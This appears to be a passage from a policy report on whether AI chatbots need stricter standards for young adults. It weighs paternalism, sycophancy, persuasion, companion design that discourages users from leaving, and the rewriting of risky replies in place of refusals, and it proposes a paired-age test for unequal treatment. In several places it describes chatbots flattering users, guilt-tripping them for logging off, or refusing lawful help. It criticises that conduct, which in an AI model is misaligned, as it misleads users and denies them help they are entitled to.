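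The main reason to raise the standard for everyone comes from Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), who argue in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* that systems which protect the people least able to protect themselves tend to make everyone safer. A company that raised its standard for everyone would not need to sort adults by age. But Saha, Yu and Wang also reviewed 100 studies of AI and people under 18, and found that for most of the risks, safeguards had only been proposed. Researchers had built few of these safeguards and tested fewer, and the tests often measured technical performance rather than harm. A company that extends teenage protections to adults may therefore be relying on measures that nobody has shown to work for teenagers.

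OpenAI's written rules already combine these two positions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists honesty, objectivity and avoiding sycophancy as defaults for all users, and adds safeguards only for those under 18. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow these rules.

The American Psychological Association (APA) provides the best-known support for protections up to age 25. Its June 2025 health advisory, *Artificial Intelligence and Adolescent Well-being*, describes adolescents as "generally considered to be between ages 10 and 25". The APA wants AI for adolescents to differ from AI for adults. Kaminske's *AI and Adolescent Well-Being* lists the APA's recommended differences as age-appropriate defaults, transparency, less persuasive design, human oversight and rigorous testing. Taken literally, the APA's age range means that a 24-year-old should get all of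 these.

The best argument for the APA's range is that nobody matures overnight at 18. Self-regulation is still improving at 19, and many people that age have just moved away from their families and are making some large decisions for the first time. But the advisory supports a rule at 25 less strongly than its age range suggests. Many of its recommendations involve parents, school counsellors and paediatricians, who have little part in most 23-year-olds' lives. *How AI Can Impact Adolescent Well-Being* (Gallagher, 2025) reports that the APA also expects adolescents to trust AI characters too readily, but in the NORC survey, young adults trusted information from AI no more than middle-aged people did. The APA also warns that age is "not a foolproof marker for maturity" (UNC School of Education, *Espelage joins APA advisory panel on report calling for guardrails*, 2025). OpenAI consulted the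 APA on its principles for teenagers, which stop at 17.

### Soft and hard paternalism

Anyone who wants to protect young adults from their own choices has to answer the charge of paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines this as interfering with a person's liberty, without her consent, in the belief that it will do her good. The 19th-century philosopher John Stuart Mill thought the burden of proof fell on those who object to protecting a child, but on those who want to protect an adult of sound mind.

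In Mill's most famous example, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge. Under soft paternalism, a passer-by may stop him to find out whether he knows about the damage, but must let him go if he does. Under hard paternalism, the passer-by may sometimes stop him even if he knows. For a chatbot, soft paternalism would mean making sure that a 20-year-old who wants to invest in a friend's company understands she could lose all the money she puts in, then helping her invest. Refusing to help even after she shows she understands would be hard paternalism.

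The American philosopher Joel Feinberg, who opposed hard paternalism in criminal law, held that the law should leave a choice alone if it is "voluntary enough". How voluntary it has to be depends on how large and how irreversible the possible harm is. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, lists what can make a choice less voluntary:

- coercion or duress
- a mistake about an important fact
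- an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking
- faulty reasoning
- haste

The list does not include being 20, and a 50-year-old can also be misinformed, distraught or in a hurry. Later regret does not count either. In one of Arneson's examples, young adults start smoking because it suits their image of themselves, although they know that older people tend to regret it. A soft paternalist has no reason to stop them. The long-lasting consequences of a 20-year-old's choice therefore justify taking more care to check that she understands it, but they do not justify refusing to help her.

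Arneson defends hard paternalism. He argues that interference comes in degrees, from a seat-belt law to a government that dictates people's religion, and that a very slight interference can be right if it prevents an enormous loss. This argument is persuasive, and it would justify a short delay before a chatbot transferred all of a user's savings. But the loss would be just as bad for a 45-year-old, so the argument supports a delay for users of all ages.

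Some of the rules under discussion are hardly paternalistic. For example, banning a companion chatbot from telling users it will be heartbroken when they log off restricts the company rather than the users, who never asked for such messages.

If ignorance, distress and haste are what matter, a chatbot could respond to them directly instead of using age as a proxy. *Beyond Her*, a 2026 paper on role-play companions, raises the main objection: platforms can verify an age, but detecting vulnerability may require highly sensitive guesses about someone's mental health. It therefore rejects lasting psychological profiles and suggests asking new users why they have come. A chatbot can also respond to what a user has just written without storing it, and a message saying that she has been crying for two days reveals more about her state than her date of birth would.

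The safety of advice can depend a good deal on the user's circumstances. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), judges rated the safety of chatbots' advice on a seven-point scale, with and without information about the user. For moderately vulnerable users, health advice scored about 5 without that information and about 4 with it. Financial advice to the same group scored about the same either way.

### Six candidate standards

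The table applies the report's four questions to six standards that a company might adopt for young adults.

| Standard | Larger effect at 18–25? | Greater exposure? | Longer-lasting consequences? | Would a universal rule do as well? | Case for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unrequested persuasion on contested issues | Perhaps slightly | Not compared with ages 30–49 | Possibly | Yes | Universal standard |
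| No flattery in advice on relationships or money | No sign of it | Unknown | Depends on the decision | Yes | Universal standard |
| No personas that make heavy drinking, gambling or self-harm seem normal | Unclear | Probably, for companions | Sometimes | Mostly | Universal, plus a stricter rule on gambling in student products |
| No design that discourages leaving | No sign of it | Probably, for companions | Unknown | Yes | Universal standard |
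| Referral to people as well as the chatbot | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, in a crisis | Yes | Universal standard |
| A suitable tone without condescension | Not applicable | Not applicable | Rarely | Yes, if it follows what users say | Neither |

**Unrequested persuasion.** A contested issue is one on which informed people disagree because their values differ, such as abortion. A student who asks for the best arguments on one side should get them. The Polish election experiment suggests that chatbots may persuade younger adults somewhat more, but a small study, *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), points the other way. In that study, a chatbot argued against people's answers to moral dilemmas. On whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, 39% of older adults reversed their answer, compared with 23% of younger ones. When the only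 way to save the five was to push a man off a footbridge, the figures were 41% and 32%. The percentages are consistent with groups of only 74 and 56 people, and the overall age difference was marginal in the main analysis (p = 0.08). Because the evidence is mixed, a rule against unrequested persuasion that covered only young adults might leave out the people who need it most.

OpenAI promises never to use its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT to make the model less objective. That promise covers OpenAI's own products, but another company that builds a study assistant on the same model writes its own instructions. A university that buys such an assistant should therefore put this standard in the contract.

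**Flattery.** Cheng and colleagues found no difference by age in how flattery affected people's judgement of their own quarrels. They didn't test financial advice, but flattery about a bad investment could cost a 60-year-old more than a student. ITIF, an American technology think tank, raises a serious objection in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), which calls sycophancy too broad a term to regulate because users disagree about where politeness becomes flattery. ITIF is right about tone, and a Californian bill against "excessively sycophantic" replies would invite that dispute.

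Judgement is easier to test than tone. A tester can describe the same quarrel to a chatbot twice, once as the student and once as her flatmate. If the chatbot sides with the writer both times, it is flattering them. To test financial advice, the tester can present the same plan first as their own and then as a friend's, and check whether the assessment changes. ITIF also argues, correctly, that users prefer flattering models, but people who mistake flattery for an honest opinion have not knowingly chosen it. Someone who asks for a pep talk has knowingly chosen encouragement, so the chatbot should give them one.

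Self-harm is the easiest area in which to set a standard for personas, because the World Health Organization's advice on portraying suicide already applies to every audience. A rule for all users would also work for personas that treat constant drunkenness as normal. That rule should cover characters the company supplies, but leave adults free to write their own stories about alcoholics.

Of the six, gambling provides the best case for a distinct standard. In Britain, problem gambling is much more common among young gamblers than among gamblers in general, and the law already sets a lower stake limit for them. This isn't evidence that chatbots cause any of the harm, but a company that makes an app for students could still exclude betting personas and promotions altogether, even if a general assistant may lawfully show them to adults. Students would lose almost nothing, and the company wouldn't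 have to check anyone's age.

**Leaving.** In the four-week ChatGPT trial, older participants were more likely to end up emotionally dependent, so there is no obvious reason to limit this standard to people under 25. Current models may behave only slightly better with young people than with adults. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) found that models passed 2.7 percentage points more of the checks for harmful behaviour in scenarios about teenagers than in matching scenarios about adults. The gap was smaller for emotional dependence, and its uncertainty interval included zero.

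Companies already have some suitable rules. OpenAI promises not to train its models to increase "non-beneficial time-on-site" for any user. Its *Strong Teen Safety Protections* lists infinite scroll as off by default in its video app, Sora, but only for teenagers. ITIF opposes compulsory time limits and break reminders, but it also criticises companions that become "sad" when a child fails to log in, and wants parental controls to address this behaviour. A 20-year-old's parents usually don't control her settings, so the simplest protection is to forbid the behaviour for everyone.

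**Referral.** In a second advisory, from November 2025, the American Psychological Association (2025) warns consumers in general that most chatbots people use for mental-health advice were not designed to give clinical feedback and often lack adequate safety protocols. The Jed Foundation, a charity that works to prevent suicide among young people, considers the advisory especially relevant to teenagers and young adults in *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support*. Both views are consistent with a duty to refer any user in danger, though the right contact will vary. A student may need her university's counselling service, while a 45-year-old employee may have one through work. A chatbot can ask users where they study or work to find the right contact.

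**Tone.** Safety tests can encourage condescension. *GrandGuard* (2026) is a benchmark of 10,404 labelled prompts and replies concerning older adults. A reply counts as safe only if it avoids harm and explicitly acknowledges the user's age-related vulnerability. A similar test for young adults would require a chatbot to remind a 20-year-old of her age every time it advised her against a loan. It would be better to have no age-based rule on tone. The chatbot can explain a term if the user seems not to know it, and stop explaining when she asks it to.

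### Rewriting a risky answer

When a chatbot's draft reply is risky, the usual safeguard is to refuse. An, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CR4T*, propose rewriting it for adolescents instead, because a refusal can end a conversation in which someone was looking for help. Their system works in four steps:

1. A classifier assigns the user's message to one of five areas: sex and boundaries, abuse, self-harm, risky or illegal behaviour, or drugs and alcohol.
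2. The chatbot drafts a reply.
3. Other software checks whether the draft is unsafe or is a refusal. If it is neither, the user gets it unchanged.
4. Otherwise a model rewrites the draft, removing whatever increases the risk and adding guidance suited to that area.

An and colleagues report that this greatly reduced both unsafe replies and refusals. Their reason for avoiding refusals is at least as strong for adults, who can open an app without safeguards more easily than a supervised 14-year-old can. But the added guidance needs to change for adults. On drugs and alcohol, the system is meant to discourage use, but an adult who asks about the effects of a legal drink should mainly get accurate information. The classifier also chose the wrong area about 15% of the time, so someone who asks about a sad novel could get unwanted advice on self-harm.

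*SaplingGuard* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that rewrites a user's request before the chatbot receives it. The software builds a profile of each adolescent, covering age, family, friends, personality and mood, and uses it to look for risks. In tests on 276 short dialogues with nine models, it reduced harmful replies from 17.1% to 5.3%, but the paper leaves the effect on usefulness mostly to future work. Adults also have good reason to object to software that profiles their families and changes their questions before the chatbot answers them. Rewriting the reply is the better method for young adults, because it leaves their questions unchanged and needs no profile.

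### A study companion for universities

A study companion sold to universities shows how the standards would work together. The developer could give the model these instructions:

- Help students understand their work. Offer a guiding question first, and a full explanation if they want one.
- Judge plans and quarrels on their merits. Be kind in tone without changing the verdict.
- On contested issues, set out the main views. Argue for one only on request.
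- Never claim to be a student, and never make anyone feel guilty for leaving.
- When a problem needs a person, name the right university service. If someone is in danger, give crisis contacts first.
- Don't guess anyone's age. Use a stated age only where it changes the facts or the law.
- If a draft answer is risky, rewrite it. Refuse only what would be wrong to give to any adult.

None of these instructions mentions people under 26. However, the university earns fees from students who stay, so it has a conflict of interest that the contract should address.

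That conflict would matter if a 19-year-old asked whether to leave her course for a friend's start-up. In a good reply, the companion would ask whether the job comes with a salary and a written contract, without calling the plan brave or reckless. It would explain that share options let her buy shares later at a fixed price but are worthless if the company fails. It would also suggest asking whether the university could hold her place for a year, and name the adviser who would know. If she then called her parents controlling and wanted the companion to agree, it would say that it had heard only her side and ask what worried her parents.

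In another conversation, a student who is £300 short of her rent plans to win the money at roulette. She will bet £5 on red, double her stake after every loss, and go back to £5 after every win. A rewritten reply could show her the arithmetic, including that she loses on 19 of the 37 pockets on a European wheel. A draft that explained the system as if it worked would be risky, and a refusal would do nothing to change her plan.

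- Each winning sequence earns £5, so she needs 60 of them to make £300.
- Six losses in a row cost £5 + £10 + £20 + £40 + £80 + £160 = £315.
- The chance that a sequence begins with six losses is (19/37)⁶, or about 1.8%.
- The chance of completing 60 sequences without this happening is about 0.982⁶⁰, or 33%.

She would therefore have about a two in three chance of losing £315 in a single bad run before she had won her rent. The reply could then include instructions for applying to the university's hardship fund. This reply respects her right to gamble, corrects a mistake about an important fact, and would be just as useful to someone aged 45.

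### The same request at 19, 24 and 45

To check whether the companion treats students differently when they mention their age, the developer could expand the comparison based on KIDBench into a full paired-age test:

1. Write several hundred requests on subjects such as essays, money, drinking and quarrels.
2. Send each one in a new conversation, with memory off, from a user who gives no age, then from users who say they are 19, 24 and 45. Change nothing else.
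3. Remove any mention of age from the replies. Ask raters to record refusals, warnings, missing facts, referrals and what the reply recommends.
4. Repeat the test with a circumstance added at every age, such as "I've just moved away from home", to see whether the companion responds to that or only to age.

Constructed users are better for this than records of real conversations, which are often scarce and differ in much more than the user's age. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) compared companion chatbots' replies to older and younger users, but it had only 15 older and 17 younger cases for Character.AI, too few for reliable estimates.

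When refusals are rare, it takes a large test to detect a difference between ages. If the companion refuses 9% of requests at 19 and 4% at 45, the developer would need about 380 requests at each age for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Comparing all three ages with each other, and correcting for the extra comparisons, raises this to about 500 at each age.

A difference is not necessarily unfair, and the table gives examples of both kinds.

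| What changes with age | Justified adaptation | Unequal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Giving Britain's online slots limit as £2 at 19 and 24, and £5 at 45 | Leaving out a lawful option at 19 |
| Wording | Defining "share options" at 19, and offering to at 45 | Giving a simpler but less accurate answer at 19 |
| Advice | Suggesting more shares in a pension at 19, because retirement is further away | Opposing the start-up job at 19 and supporting it at 45 |
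| Referral | Mentioning a scheme that is open only to under-25s | Telling a 24-year-old to ask her parents |
| Refusal | Declining to help a 19-year-old buy alcohol in the United States | Declining to discuss a lawful investment at 19 or 24 |

Giving a user different facts, advice, referrals or refusals is justified when her own age changes the right answer, but unequal when the companion applies an assumption about people her age to her. The companion can base its wording on a guess, because an unnecessary definition wastes only a few seconds.

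*Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) examined how models write persuasive messages for different age groups. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 used the most directive language for people aged 45 to 64, while a Mistral model did so for seniors. Raters should therefore look for pushy replies to the 45-year-old as well as patronising ones to the 19-year-old, and repeat the test whenever the developer changes the underlying model.

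*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) asked six models how to quit smoking, with users from four age groups. The models mentioned prescription medicines less often to teenagers than to adults. An added instruction narrowed the gap in all six models, and in five it brought the rates for all age groups within 10 percentage points of one another. Narrowing the gap may be a mistake for teenagers, because such medicines are not recommended for minors. That reason doesn't apply to a 19-year-old, so a companion that mentioned the medicines only to the 45-year-old would treat the younger student worse.

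A 10-point tolerance would be too generous for refusals, because a gap between 9% and 4% would pass. The developer should set a smaller limit in advance and read every pair of replies in which only one is a refusal. If the companion fails, the developer can add an instruction and rerun the whole test. The rerun needs to cover every age, because the smoking instruction also made one model, Grok 4.3, so brief that it left out useful facts.
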